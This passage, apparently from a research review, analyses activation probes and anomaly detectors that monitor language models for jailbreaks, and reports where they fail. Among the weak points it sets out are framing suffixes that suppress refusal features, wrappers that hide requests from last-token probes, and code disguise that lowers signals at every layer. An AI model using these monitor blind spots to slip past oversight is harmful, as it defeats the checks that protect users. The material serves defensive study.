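| Probe | Plain, Gemma | Jailbreak, Gemma | Plain, Llama | Jailbreak, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 85% | 48% | 97% | 97% |
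| Sparse | 88% | 15% | 83% | 34% |
| Random | 0% | 0% | 99% | 99% |

As a harm monitor, the dense probe catches a larger share of jailbreaks than the sparse probe in both models, and the alarms counted as its errors are correct. The sparse probe misses 85% of the jailbreaks on Gemma and 66% on Llama because it tracks the refusal features, which are weak when a jailbreak works.

This doesn't show that the dense probe is a good monitor, because all the test prompts are harmful and the scores therefore don't measure false alarms. On Llama, the dense probe does no better than the random baseline, which flags almost everything. The dense probe may well separate harmful from harmless prompts, since the researchers used validation data to choose its layer. Checking this would require testing it on harmless prompts with the same kinds of role and story as the jailbreaks.

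### What a framing word does

Rewriting a request changes many words at once. To isolate the effect of added words, Yeo and colleagues kept the harmful request unchanged and appended a suffix that framed it as, say, fictional or satirical. The full suffixes lowered the refusal features by 72% on Gemma and 35% on Llama. Because the request stayed the same, this drop must come from the added text rather than from a less harmful request.

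Yeo and colleagues then added the suffix one token at a time. In an example from Gemma, the refusal features dropped sharply at a single framing word. After that word, reversing the harm features had much less additional effect. The researchers infer that some words affect the refusal features in much the same way as changing the harm features does.

A simple model shows two ways in which this could happen. Let h be the push that a refusal feature gets from the harm features, and s the opposing push from a framing word. The feature's strength is then

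max(0, h − s)

With h = 100 and s = 0, the strength is 100, and halving h lowers it by 50. With s = 80, the strength is 20, and halving h lowers it by only 20, because the feature cannot go below zero. The harm features still contribute as much as before, but reducing their contribution has less effect because the feature is already weak.

The framing word may instead weaken the connection itself. At the last tokens of the prompt, attention to the suffix leaves less for the request. If only a fifth of the push arrives, the strength is again 20, and halving h lowers it by only 10. Arditi and colleagues found evidence of this in a suffix that weakened the refusal direction and also drew attention away from the request. Yeo and colleagues' experiment fits either explanation.

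In both cases, the suffix comes after the request, so it doesn't change the activations on the request's own tokens. It can keep a monitor that reads the template tokens from flagging the request, but it can't affect one that reads only the request's tokens. A role or story placed before the request can change the activations on both. Even so, Yeo and colleagues found that the large differences in Gemma's harm features between disguised and plain requests came mainly from the template tokens.

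### Features that hold others down

Which features do the suppressing? Swain and Dutta (2026), in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, looked for them in five models with up to 8 billion parameters. They used transcoders, which resemble SAEs but break down the work of the small network in each layer instead of the activation. When a feature is active, it adds a vector d to the activation, and a later feature reads the activation with a vector e. The influence of feature 1 on feature 2 is

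w = d₁ · e₂

If w is negative, feature 1 suppresses feature 2. For example, if w = −0.5, a story feature with a strength of 12 lowers a safety feature's input by 6, say from 10 to 4. If the story feature's strength doubles, the input falls to −2 and the safety feature's strength is zero.

Swain and Dutta used PAIR to turn refused requests into successful jailbreaks, then tracked ten safety features in each of three chat models. Of the 30 features, 20 became weaker, and other features suppressed 19 of those 20 more than before. One feature in Qwen3-8B fell from 44.1 to 19.9 while the suppression on it more than tripled. The other ten features became stronger, usually because they were suppressed less.

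This pattern is still a correlation, so the researchers also changed the suppressing features directly, without touching the prompt.

| Change | Average change in the safety feature | Refusals that became compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressors doubled | −24% | 9% |
| Suppressors × 4 | −35% | 18% |
| Suppressors × 8 | −42% | 29% |
| Random active features × 8 | −6% | 5% |

The suppressing features have a causal effect on both the safety features and refusal. Swain and Dutta conclude that suppressing a safety feature is enough to make a model comply. This goes a little beyond the evidence, because making a story feature eight times stronger could also lead the model to write a story for other reasons. The researchers could have tested this by holding the safety feature at its original strength while they amplified its suppressors. If the models then refused again, that would show that the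 suppressors cause compliance by weakening the safety feature.

The researchers also tried the reverse on jailbroken prompts, weakening the suppressors or restoring a single safety feature. Neither did much to restore refusal, which they take as a sign that refusal depends on several features together. A monitor could track the suppressors as well as the features they suppress, but a suppressor such as a story feature is also active in harmless stories.

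### Restoring the signal

If refusal depends on many features, restoring their combined effect should work better than restoring one. Yu, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, tested this with the whole refusal direction in three chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They applied four kinds of attack, ranging from machine-found suffixes to handwritten templates, to 400 harmful requests. On average, each attack moved the activations against the refusal direction. When they reset the activations' component along this direction to its average for the requests without attacks, all four attacks succeeded far less often.

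These attacks therefore depend on a low refusal reading at the layers and tokens where Yu and colleagues intervened. One of the four attacks, PAIR, had successful prompts with a high refusal reading at the late layer that Chua and colleagues plotted for a newer Llama model. These findings are compatible if the reading that matters for refusal occurs earlier in the model. Resetting the reading may stop a jailbreak simply by forcing a refusal, so it doesn't rule out other effects of the attack.

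In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) split each role-play wrapper into a persona, a scenario, and closing instructions about the task and the form of the answer. Without a persona, adding the scenario to the instructions raised harmful compliance by 38.4 percentage points on average, and adding the instructions to the scenario raised it by 53.7 points. The scenario and the instructions each had a larger effect when the other was present. Adding the persona to both raised compliance by another 12.4 points. Testing a phrase on its own can therefore underestimate its effect in a full wrapper.

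They then kept the wrapped prompt but shifted the activations just before the reply towards their average when the scenario was absent. Harmful compliance fell by 54.5 points on Llama and 71.7 on Gemma, but refusals of matched harmless requests rose by 33.5 and 87.4 points. The shift restored refusal but not the model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, so a developer could not use it as a safeguard.

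### Backup features

Refusal may also have backups that no monitor would detect in normal use. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025) searched the same Gemma and Llama chat models for sets of features that a model needs in order to refuse. They erased large groups of features, then narrowed each group to the features that mattered. Erasing the final sets jailbroke Llama on 70% of 861 harmful prompts and Gemma on 33%. Erasing the same number of random active features produced no jailbreaks on Llama and five on Gemma.

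Many of the features in these sets were inactive on the prompts in question and seemed to do nothing, so the researchers erased only the active ones. The number of jailbreaks then dropped from about 600 to 372 on Llama and from about 280 to 103 on Gemma. Prakash and colleagues conclude that some inactive features become active when others are erased and take over part of their function. They call this the hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one.

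The evidence for backups is stronger on Gemma than on Llama. On Llama, 74% of the silent features became active at special tokens, nearly all of them at the token that marks the beginning of the text. That token comes before the request, so its activation cannot contain information about what the user wants, and a feature that switches on there does so because other features were erased, not because the request is harmful. Yeo and colleagues left this token out of their own analysis because its activations are abnormally large. On Gemma, the features switched on at a wider range of tokens. When the researchers forced them on during a harmless question about meditation, Gemma called meditation potentially harmful or refused to answer.

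Backup features would make it risky to judge a monitor by the few features it reads. One refusal feature could weaken while others still make the model refuse, or a feature that never registered in tests could turn out to matter. But Prakash and colleagues switched features off by hand, and it is not known whether jailbreaks also activate the backups. If they do, the backups are evidently too weak to make the model refuse when a jailbreak succeeds.

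Refusal directions overlap in function too. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) identifies several distinct directions for different kinds of refusal, but reports that steering along any of them has the same effect. Directions can therefore measure different things even when steering along them changes the model's behavior in the same way.

The number of refusal features a monitor would need probably depends on the model. Switching off one of the top ten features turned an average of 72% of refusals into compliance in Gemma-2-2B but only 36% in Qwen3-8B, which refuses more often. Swain and Dutta suggest that better-trained models spread refusal over more features. Two models are limited evidence, especially since this Gemma was a base model without chat training. If Swain and Dutta are right, the seven features that Yeo and colleagues found in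 a small model would cover even less of the refusal signal in a large one.

The SAE itself adds uncertainty. Yeo and colleagues used SAEs that other researchers had trained on base models, and *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* reports that SAEs trained without chat data reconstruct the refusal direction poorly. When Yeo and colleagues trained Gemma's SAEs further on chat conversations, the cosine similarity between the refusal direction and its reconstruction rose from 0.86 to 0.98. Prakash and colleagues cite a finding that two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points share only about 30% of their features. A developer who retrains the SAE may therefore have to find the refusal features again and set new thresholds.

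## A last-token probe that misses requests visible earlier

Text added after a request doesn't change the activations on the request itself, but it can change the activation at the prompt's last token, which is the only one many monitors read. Reading only that activation is reasonable because attention can carry information from the whole prompt to the last token, and the model uses the activation there to predict the first word of its reply. In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) measured how many wrapped requests such a monitor misses, then looked for signs of them at earlier tokens.

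### The same requests, plain and wrapped

The probes follow the design of SafeSwitch, a safety system with two stages. A probe reads the last token of the prompt, and a second component makes the model refuse only if the probe's score exceeds a threshold. The system therefore misses any harmful request that the probe misses. Doda used the published SafeSwitch probe for Llama-3.1-8B and trained similar ones for Mistral-7B and OLMo3-7B. The training data contained plain harmful and harmless prompts but no jailbreaks.

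For the test, Doda made 900 prompts by placing harmful requests from outside the training data in published jailbreak templates. The harmless look-alikes came from XSTest, a collection of innocent questions that sound dangerous, such as one about Harry Potter's criminal history. The threshold was 0.5.

| Share flagged by the last-token probe | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
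| Plain requests | 95.0% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| Wrapped requests | 72.2% | 86.9% | 63.6% |
| Harmless look-alikes | 23.0% | 32.5% | 36.0% |

The first two rows use the same requests, so the wrappers must account for the drop. The probes also flagged 96 to 100% of plain harmful requests from two other collections, so unfamiliar requests don't explain it.

Lowering the threshold would not help much. On Llama, the look-alikes score 0.229 on average, while the missed jailbreaks that Doda examined token by token average 0.174. A threshold low enough to catch most of those jailbreaks would also flag a large share of the look-alikes.

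Doda did not check whether the models complied with the wrapped requests, and a miss matters less if the model refuses anyway. But the misses may include many successful jailbreaks. Zhao and colleagues found that the last token of the whole prompt encodes refusal more strongly than harmfulness. Harmfulness and refusal nearly always occur together in the plain prompts used for training, so a probe at that position may learn to predict refusal. It would then mainly miss harmful requests that the model is about to answer.

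Reading only the last token may also make a monitor look better in tests than it is. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) compared SAE features at the last token of the prompt with those at the last token of the user's message, four tokens earlier. The later position separated malicious from harmless prompts better, with an average AUROC of 0.904 against 0.867. But 46% of its features were shortcuts that work on particular datasets and generalise poorly, compared with 30% at the earlier position.

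### Why a wider probe doesn't help

The SafeSwitch probe first multiplies the activation by a matrix W with 64 rows, then computes its score from the 64 resulting numbers. A change to the activation at right angles to all 64 rows does not affect the score. Doda tested adding rows as a remedy, up to 1,024, and the results differed by model. The share of wrapped requests flagged rose from 72.2% to 78.0% on Llama, moved up and down between 83.1% and 91.9% on Mistral, and fell from 63.6% to 55.7% on OLMo3.

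To find out what the 64-row probe misses, Doda subtracted the average activation on harmless training prompts from the average on missed jailbreaks. Call the resulting direction d. Part of d lies in the space that the rows of W span, and the rest lies at right angles to it. If Πd is the part inside, the share of d that can affect the score is

visible share = |Πd|² / |d|²

Suppose activations had three coordinates and W registered only the first two. If d = (1, 0, 7), the visible share is 1 / (1 + 49), or 2%.

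For missed jailbreaks, the visible share is 3.5% on Llama, 2.4% on Mistral and 3.2% on OLMo3. The direction that separates plain harmful prompts from harmless ones in the training data has a visible share of 9.0 to 12.6%. An activation in these models has 4,096 numbers, so a random direction would have an average visible share of 64 / 4,096, or about 1.6%. The share for missed jailbreaks is at most around twice this chance level, while the share for the training direction is six to eight times the chance level.

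The visible share of 2.4 to 3.5% is less striking than it sounds, for two reasons. It is based on squared lengths, so the probe still detects 15 to 19% of the length of d. Part of the result also follows from how the prompts were selected. Missed jailbreaks are by definition those that the probe scores like harmless prompts, so they should differ from harmless prompts mostly in ways that the probe ignores. Many of those differences are probably in prompt length and style, which a monitor for harm should ignore. The low share describes the misses well, but it doesn't show that the other 96 to 98% contains a signal of harm.

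With 1,024 rows, even a random direction would have a visible share of about 25%, so the wider probes probably have access to much more of d. Yet they are no more reliable, likely because of the training data. The narrow probe already separates plain harmful prompts from harmless ones almost perfectly, so training on those prompts does little to make a wider probe use the extra information.

In Doda's comparison of caught and missed jailbreaks, the direction that separates the two groups has a cosine similarity of 0.32 to 0.39 with the plain harmful direction, rising to 0.68 to 0.78 within the space that the probe reads. The probe therefore catches a wrapped request mainly when the activation at its last token still resembles that of a plain harmful request.

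### The probe's scores on the request itself

Doda then applied the same probe to every token of the missed jailbreaks. Searching for the request's exact sequence of tokens located it inside the wrapper in 87 of 250 misses on Llama, 65 of 118 on Mistral and 127 of 328 on OLMo3. In all 279 cases, the probe's score exceeded the threshold somewhere on the request and fell below it by the last token. The highest score on the request averaged at least 0.946 on each model, while the last-token score averaged between 0.121 and 0.174. In a control with plain harmful requests, the last-token score averaged at least 0.889.

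The 279 cases make up 40% of the misses. In the rest, the wrapper may have altered or split the request, which could well make it harder to detect at any token.

Doda tested a monitor that uses the probe's highest score over all tokens, which would catch a request the probe responds to before the last token. It flagged 100% of the jailbreaks on all three models, but also 100% of the harmless look-alikes. On Llama, the look-alikes' highest scores averaged 0.998, the same as the average for the harmful requests inside missed jailbreaks.

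That makes the 279 detections much weaker evidence that the probe recognised harm. The comparison isn't exact, because the maximum score for look-alikes covers the whole prompt, possibly including template tokens that are the same in every prompt. A high score on one of those tokens would trigger the alarm every time. But the study didn't test how the probe scores the tokens of harmless requests inside the same wrappers. The probe was trained only on last tokens, so its scores on other tokens may mean little.

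### Combining scores over tokens

Even a probe that is reliable at every position would have trouble with the maximum. Suppose each harmless token has a 1% chance of a score above the threshold, independently of the others. A harmless prompt of 100 tokens then sets off the alarm with probability

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Real scores on neighbouring tokens are correlated, which lowers the figure, but the problem still grows with prompt length. Averaging has the opposite problem, because the other tokens in a long prompt dilute a request's high scores. If 20 tokens of a request score 10 and all other tokens score −1, the average is 1.2 in a prompt of 100 tokens and −0.78 in a prompt of 1,000.

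McKenzie and colleagues considered six ways of combining tokens, including the average, the maximum, the last token, the highest average over a short window, and attention pooling. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes attention pooling as a weighted average in which a trained vector scores each token and higher-scoring tokens count for more.

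Kramár and colleagues compared such rules on extremely long prompts, most of them close to a million tokens of code. Some of the prompts contained a request for help with a cyberattack. The probes in this table were trained only on short prompts.

| Rule for combining tokens | Attacks missed | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention pooling | 87.9% | 0.0% |
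| Sum of 20 separate maxima | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Highest weighted average over 10 tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |

The window in the last row is short enough that averaging doesn't hide a brief request, and long enough that one odd token rarely triggers the monitor. Production probes smooth their scores for a similar reason.

Taking the maximum score across tokens does not always work as badly as it did for Doda. Two probes that Kramár and colleagues trained using the maximum flagged only 4.7% and 6.0% of short, harmless questions about cybersecurity. Such training penalises a high score on any token in a harmless prompt, while training on last tokens alone does not limit scores on earlier tokens. Attention pooling also improved after training on long prompts, missing 1.3% of long attacks and flagging 1.2% of long harmless prompts, but the training cost 22 times as much.

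A rule can also require more than one piece of evidence. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) traces many false alarms to a few technical terms in harmless conversations about biology or chemistry. Its probe averages the scores in every window of 16 tokens, then averages the eight highest results. Training also penalizes uneven scores in harmless conversations. At a false-positive rate of 1%, recall rose by about 36% relative to strong earlier probes.

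The windows overlap, so one extreme token raises the average of all 16 windows that contain it, and those windows can account for all eight of the highest averages. The rule therefore offers less protection against isolated words than He and colleagues suggest when they describe it as requiring several windows to support an alarm. They acknowledge that the probe still does worse in long professional conversations full of technical terms.

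### Comparing whole sequences

As an alternative to the maximum, Doda looks at how the activations develop over the user's message, which Doda calls a trajectory. The four-step method compares two models of what a trajectory normally looks like, one for harmful prompts and one for harmless prompts.

The monitor first reduces each token's activation to 64 numbers, which are its coordinates along the 64 directions in which the training activations vary most. These directions are found with principal component analysis.

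The second step is to fit one hidden Markov model to the harmful training prompts and another to the harmless ones. In a hidden Markov model, a sequence moves between a small number of unobserved states, two in this case, each with its own typical range of readings. Fitting the model estimates how likely the sequence is to stay in a state or switch at the next token.

Third, calculate how probable the new prompt's readings z₁, …, z_T are under each model, and compare the two:

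s = (1/T) · [log p_harm(z₁, …, z_T) − log p_harmless(z₁, …, z_T)]

A positive s means the harmful model fits better. If a message has 50 tokens and the two logarithms are −4,000 and −4,100, then s = 100 / 50 = 2. Dividing by the number of tokens T limits the influence of any one token. In this example, a token that favours the harmful model by 10 adds only 0.2 to s.

Fourth, set the threshold that best separates the harmful from the harmless training prompts. Doda did not adjust it on jailbreaks or look-alikes.

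| Share flagged by the trajectory model | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All wrapped requests | 98.1% | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| Wrapped requests that the last-token probe missed | 94.4% | 89.8% | 94.5% |
| Harmless look-alikes | 9.5% | 15.0% | 6.0% |

The trajectory model does better than the last-token probe on both jailbreaks and look-alikes. Running the two together would add little recall, because in the study the last-token probe catches only 3 jailbreaks on Llama, 15 on Mistral and 9 on OLMo3 that the trajectory model misses.

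It is less clear what the trajectory model detects, because none of the tests put harmless requests in the same wrappers. XSTest questions contain alarming words but no role-play or lengthy instructions. Both hidden Markov models were trained only on plain prompts, so wrapped prompts probably fit both poorly, and the score depends on which model fits them better. If the harmful training prompts were more varied than the harmless ones, the harmful model would allow for a wider range of readings and could fit almost any unusual text better than the harmless model does. The monitor would then flag harmless requests in a jailbreak template as readily as harmful ones.

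Length is another possible explanation. Longer look-alikes tend to score higher, with rank correlations between length and score of 0.30 to 0.48. The correlations are weaker among jailbreaks, between −0.03 and 0.29, and Doda concludes that the score does not simply measure length. But a template with a request inside it is much longer than a single question, so even a moderate effect of length could widen the gap between the two groups.

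It's also uncertain whether the order of the tokens matters. Doda says that scores for missed jailbreaks are high on the request and then collapse, but scores for the plain prompts in the control don't collapse, so the hidden Markov models had little chance to learn that pattern. The gain may come mostly from using all the user's tokens instead of one. The study doesn't include the natural comparison, a probe that averages the same tokens. Hazimeh and colleagues' prompt probe did average all the tokens, and it stopped nearly all rewritten requests on one diffusion model.

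Doda presents the trajectory model as a diagnostic tool, not a finished monitor, and leaves the question of attackers who know about it to future work. Monitors can also keep reading activations during the reply, where *TrajGuard* (2026) finds that the activations of jailbreaks drift away from those of harmless text.

### From tokens to layers

A signal can fade between layers as well as between tokens. In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026), the average reading along a harmfulness direction rose steadily from layer 8 to layer 32 on harmful prompts and stayed near zero on harmless ones. *Multilingual Safety Signals Are Multi-Layered* (2026) finds that layers also differ in what they respond to. In the model it examines, layer 3 mainly captures words and local meaning, layer 7 concrete harmful scenarios, layer 11 harmful intent and deception, and layer 15 broader violations of safety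 policy.

A model can still answer a harmful request after its middle layers clearly signal danger. *SafeDepth* (2026) reports that 62 of 200 harmful prompts registered as dangerous at layer 20 and still got a harmful answer. In six cases, skipping a single later layer turned a safe refusal into harmful compliance. These cases are direct evidence that later layers help turn a signal of danger into a refusal, but they are too few to establish how often a single layer matters that much.

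Changes to the wording around a harmful request can weaken the signal a monitor reads, and the layers affected depend on the change. In *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition*, Liu, He and colleagues trained a small probe on the last token at every layer of several Llama and Qwen models, then tested the probes on harmful prompts altered in 16 ways, such as by adding a fictional framing before or after the text. In two of the models, text before the request left detection high in the early layers but reduced it sharply in the deeper ones. Text after the request mostly disrupted detection in the middle layers. No layer caught harmful prompts under every kind of change, but layers that did poorly on one kind often did well on another.

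This complicates Doda's result. Doda varied the token and the width of the probe but not the layer, so a request that a probe misses at the last token might still be detectable there at another layer.

Liu and colleagues combined five to eight layers into one monitor, picking layers whose responses differed from each other. It flagged 91% of a collection of jailbreak prompts, while three earlier monitors that also use a model's internal signals flagged 67 to 72%. An attacker who knows the monitor also finds it harder to evade than a monitor that reads a single layer.

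The training data used descriptions of sexually explicit images as harmful examples and household scenes as harmless ones. A probe could separate these by subject matter alone, and the probes already separated them very well after the first layer, when the last token has gathered information from earlier tokens only once. The monitor might therefore flag jailbreaks partly because they look nothing like household scenes. It doesn't flag everything unfamiliar, since it distinguished harmful multi-turn conversations from harmless ones with 97% accuracy. But the jailbreak collection contains only attacks, so the 91% figure doesn't measure false alarms.

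Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, track a prompt through all the layers without training on any jailbreaks. At each layer, they rank 800 harmless and 800 harmful reference prompts by distance from the new prompt's last-token activation and record the ranks of the nearest harmless ones. If the 40 closest references are all harmful, the first harmless one has rank 41. An ordinary prompt has low ranks throughout. A jailbreak tends to sit closer to harmful prompts in the middle layers and move towards harmless ones later, so its ranks rise and then fall. An anomaly detector trained on the rank patterns of harmless prompts flags prompts that deviate from them.

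On Llama-2-7B, this monitor caught 95% of jailbreaks that used machine-found suffixes, with false-positive rates of 5% on ordinary prompts and 2% on harmless look-alikes. A quarter of its harmless reference prompts were look-alikes, which probably helped keep the second rate low. When Zhang and colleagues trained several other monitors on look-alikes too, false alarms usually fell, but most of those monitors also caught fewer jailbreaks. As in Doda's tests, the look-alikes had alarming words but no wrappers.

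*What Intermediate Layers Know* (Nikolenko, Papucci et al., 2026) shows how much the choice of harmless prompts can matter. The researchers estimated the model's uncertainty about the next token at eight layers and measured whether it tended to rise or fall over the prompt. This trend separated harmful from harmless prompts best at roughly 50 to 85% of the model's depth, with an average AUROC of 0.941 on Llama. The average dropped to 0.348 when harmless prompts that closely resembled harmful ones replaced the ordinary ones. An AUROC below 0.5 means the harmless prompts usually looked more suspicious than the harmful ones. The researchers conclude that the trend reflects how a prompt is put together rather than whether it is harmful. Their harmful prompts were mostly plain requests, so the results are limited evidence about wrappers.

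### Attacks that are faint at every layer

Reading many layers helps only if at least one of them gives a strong signal, or if the monitor can add up weak ones. In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) trained a classifier for each layer of a Llama model. While the model processed a prompt, they skipped every layer whose classifier estimated the probability of a jailbreak at more than 0.7. This stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks and disrupted the answers to 6 of 100 harmless prompts.

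Most of the 22 jailbreaks that still worked told the model to adopt a persona, often repeating the instruction throughout the prompt. Kadali and Papalexakis also point to attacks that spread their influence over several layers, or that are weak at each one, but don't say how many there were. The experiment tested an intervention, but an alarm that required at least one layer to pass 0.7 would have the same gap.

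They suggest accumulating evidence across layers instead. Suppose five layers each put the probability of a jailbreak at 0.6, starting from even odds, so none passes a threshold of 0.7. If the layers were independent, their odds would multiply to 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, a probability of 88%. But neighbouring layers carry much of the same information, so five readings of 0.6 may provide little more evidence than one. This is a good reason to choose layers that respond differently, as Liu and colleagues do. The threshold for the combined score also has to allow for harmless prompts that look slightly suspicious at every layer.

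In *HARC*, code-disguised prompts had low readings for both harmfulness and refusal at layer 27 of Llama, and this pattern held across the layers where the two signals are clearly separate. Adding up the readings from those layers would therefore give a monitor little evidence that a request was harmful.

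## Alarms for unusual activations

An anomaly detector is a monitor that can work without any examples of jailbreaks. It compares each new activation with the activations from a set of normal prompts, its reference data, and raises an alarm when the new one lies too far from them. Researchers also call this out-of-distribution detection. An abnormally low signal can set off the alarm just as an abnormally high one can.

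### Measuring distance

Activations vary a lot in some directions and very little in others, so a shift of 5 units may be routine in one direction and extreme in another. Ordinary (Euclidean) distance ignores this, while the Mahalanobis distance corrects for it. Let μ be the mean of the reference activations and Σ their covariance matrix, which contains the variance of each number and the covariance of each pair. The squared distance of a new activation x is then

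d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

If the numbers are uncorrelated, this is the same as measuring each deviation in standard deviations, squaring it, and adding up the squares. If they are correlated, combinations that break the usual pattern count as more distant. *How is BERT surprised?* (2021) notes that the most distant activations are also the least likely under a normal distribution fitted to the reference data.

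The correction can matter a lot. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) compared 10,000 safe texts with 2,000 toxic ones and got an AUROC of 0.944 with Mahalanobis distance and 0.733 with Euclidean distance. Their vectors came from separate text-embedding models, not from a chat model's activations.

### Harm without refusal

Suppose a detector uses only two readings, harmfulness h and refusal r, both measured from their reference averages. Each has a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9 because requests with a strong harmfulness signal nearly always have a strong refusal signal too. The formula becomes

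d² = (h² − 1.8hr + r²) / 0.19

If the readings are normally distributed, 1% of reference prompts score above 9.2, which can serve as the threshold.

| Prompt | h | r | d² | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request that the model refuses | 2 | 2 | 4.2 | Silent |
| Jailbreak that suppresses refusal | 2 | 0 | 21.1 | Goes off |
| Jailbreak that suppresses both signals | 0 | 0 | 0 | Silent |

The combination of 2 and 0 is unusual, although neither reading is unusual on its own. This alarm should therefore catch attacks like the persona prompts in *HARC*, which left harmfulness high and refusal low on Llama, and the rewritten prompts, which left harmfulness low and refusal high. Code disguise lowered both readings, which puts a prompt near the centre of the reference data, where the alarm is least likely to go off.

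A jailbreak that only partly suppresses refusal can also escape the alarm. If the refusal reading falls only from 2 to 1, the score is 7.4 and the alarm doesn't go off. The refusal features that Yeo and colleagues measured on Llama fell by just 40% on average. But a harmless question that sounds dangerous might have a harmfulness reading of 1.5 and no refusal signal. Its score would be 11.8, so the alarm would go off even though the model is right to answer.

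### What the reference data must contain

The correlation in the example comes from harmful requests that the model refused. Without them, the detector's data doesn't show that harmfulness and refusal go together. Suppose an operator collects only harmless prompts, and the two readings vary independently among them, each with a variance of 1. Then d² = h² + r², so the jailbreak at (2, 0) scores 4 and the refused request at (2, 2) scores 8. Both fall below the threshold, and the jailbreak looks more normal than the refused request. If the readings varied less among harmless prompts, both requests might set off the alarm, but only because their signals are strong. The missing refusal would still lower the jailbreak's score.

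A random sample of traffic may contain too few harmful requests to show the correlation between the two readings. Suppose each reading has a variance of 0.1 among harmless prompts, and refused harmful requests score 1.9 higher on both. In an equal mixture of the two groups the correlation is 0.9, but if only one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, it drops to about 0.03. The operator therefore has to add refused harmful requests to the sample. A mixture of two groups isn't normally distributed, so it is also safer to set the threshold from the scores of reference prompts than from the formula.

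### From two readings to thousands

Using the whole activation instead of two chosen readings makes a small change harder to detect. For normally distributed activations of D numbers, d² averages D, with a standard deviation of √(2D). When D is 4,096, the standard deviation is about 91 and the 99% threshold is about 4,310. The combination (2, 0) raises the expected d² by only 19, so the alarm would catch fewer than 2% of such jailbreaks. Real jailbreaks may change more than two readings, but Kadali and Papalexakis found that they cause subtle, localised changes on top of mostly normal processing.

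In contrast, if the variance of harmless traffic rises by just 10% in every direction, more than 95% of harmless prompts exceed the same threshold. A detector on the full activation can thus miss a jailbreak and still raise many false alarms after a harmless change in how people use the model. The detector also needs a lot of reference data, because the covariance matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries and the formula doesn't work unless there are more reference prompts than dimensions.

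### Where jailbreaks lie among 30,000 prompts

Anomaly detection can catch jailbreaks only if their activations fall outside the normal range. In *Shaping the Safety Boundaries*, Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025) examined this using the last-token activations of 32,507 prompts in the chat model Vicuna-7B: 20,000 harmless prompts, 8,556 harmful requests without a jailbreak, and 3,951 jailbreaks produced by seven methods. Earlier studies had typically used about 100 prompts and disagreed about where jailbreaks lie. In one comparison, jailbreaks appeared close to harmless prompts with 60 prompts of each type, but separate from both the harmless prompts and the harmful requests with 500 of each.

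Gao and colleagues found that most jailbreaks lay outside the cluster formed by harmful requests. At every layer, a ball centred on the harmful requests' activations and just large enough to contain 80% of them contained less than 40% of the jailbreaks. But lying outside this cluster doesn't make a prompt unusual, since harmless prompts lie outside it too. In the researchers' two-dimensional maps, jailbreaks formed their own regions in the early layers. This separation would help an anomaly detector, but the jailbreaks moved closer to harmless prompts in the middle layers.

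Harmful and harmless prompts overlapped in most of the two-dimensional maps. This overlap doesn't justify the researchers' conclusion that no linear boundary separates them, because the maps leave out most of a 4,096-dimensional space. In other studies, linear probes separate plain harmful prompts from harmless ones very well.

They also shifted the activations of harmful requests in random directions. The refusal rate started above 99% and fell steeply over a certain range of distances, and they interpreted this range as a "safety boundary". However, they counted every reply without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack, and a large random shift may just garble the reply.

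Their defence pulls activations back towards the harmful cluster instead of raising an alarm. In a few layers, it replaces outlying numbers x in the activation with

x′ = μ + α · tanh(β(x − μ))

Here μ is the average of the layer's numbers on harmful prompts. The constant α limits how far x′ can be from μ, and β controls how soon the limit takes effect. With μ = 0, α = 2 and β = 0.5, a value of 0.5 becomes 0.49 and 6 becomes 1.99.

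An automatic search chose the layers. It started from layers 2 and 12 and settled mainly on 5 and 12 in Vicuna-7B and on 2 and 12 in Llama 2. That starting point makes the result weak evidence that early and middle layers matter most for jailbreaks, though Gao and colleagues see it as confirmation.

They tested the defence on 50 harmful requests and measured the share that each model refused.

| Attack | Llama 2, before | Llama 2, after | Vicuna-7B, before | Vicuna-7B, after |
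|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-found suffix (GCG) | 50% | 100% | 4% | 100% |
| Machine-found readable text (AutoDAN) | 98% | 100% | 6% | 44% |
| Rewriting (PAIR) | 72% | 92% | 30% | 76% |
| Nested scenes (DeepInception) | 74% | 100% | 10% | 58% |

The headline figure of over 98% holds for Llama 2, but the average for the four attacks on Vicuna-7B is about 70%. The researchers attribute the gap to Vicuna's lack of safety training, which leaves its boundary unclear. The quality of answers to ordinary prompts was 3.33 out of 5 with the defence and 3.28 without it. A simpler method, in which the model first analyses the user's intention, stopped all four attacks on Vicuna-7B, but it took almost twice as long per query and answer quality fell to 2.69.

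With the defence in place, every jailbreak activation lay inside the ball. This may be largely because the squeezing pulls any outlying activation towards the same centre. The researchers give the figure only for jailbreaks, so activations from harmless prompts might also end up inside the ball.

### Tests of mechanistic anomaly detection

Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for outputs that a model produces by an unusual internal process, even if the outputs seem normal. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, set out the idea in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. Its example is a model that predicts what security cameras will show in a vault that holds a diamond. The predicted images look the same whether the diamond stays in the vault or a thief tampers with the cameras, so only the model's internal processing could distinguish the two cases. Applied to jailbreaks, such a detector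 would look for an unusual process behind a model's compliance.

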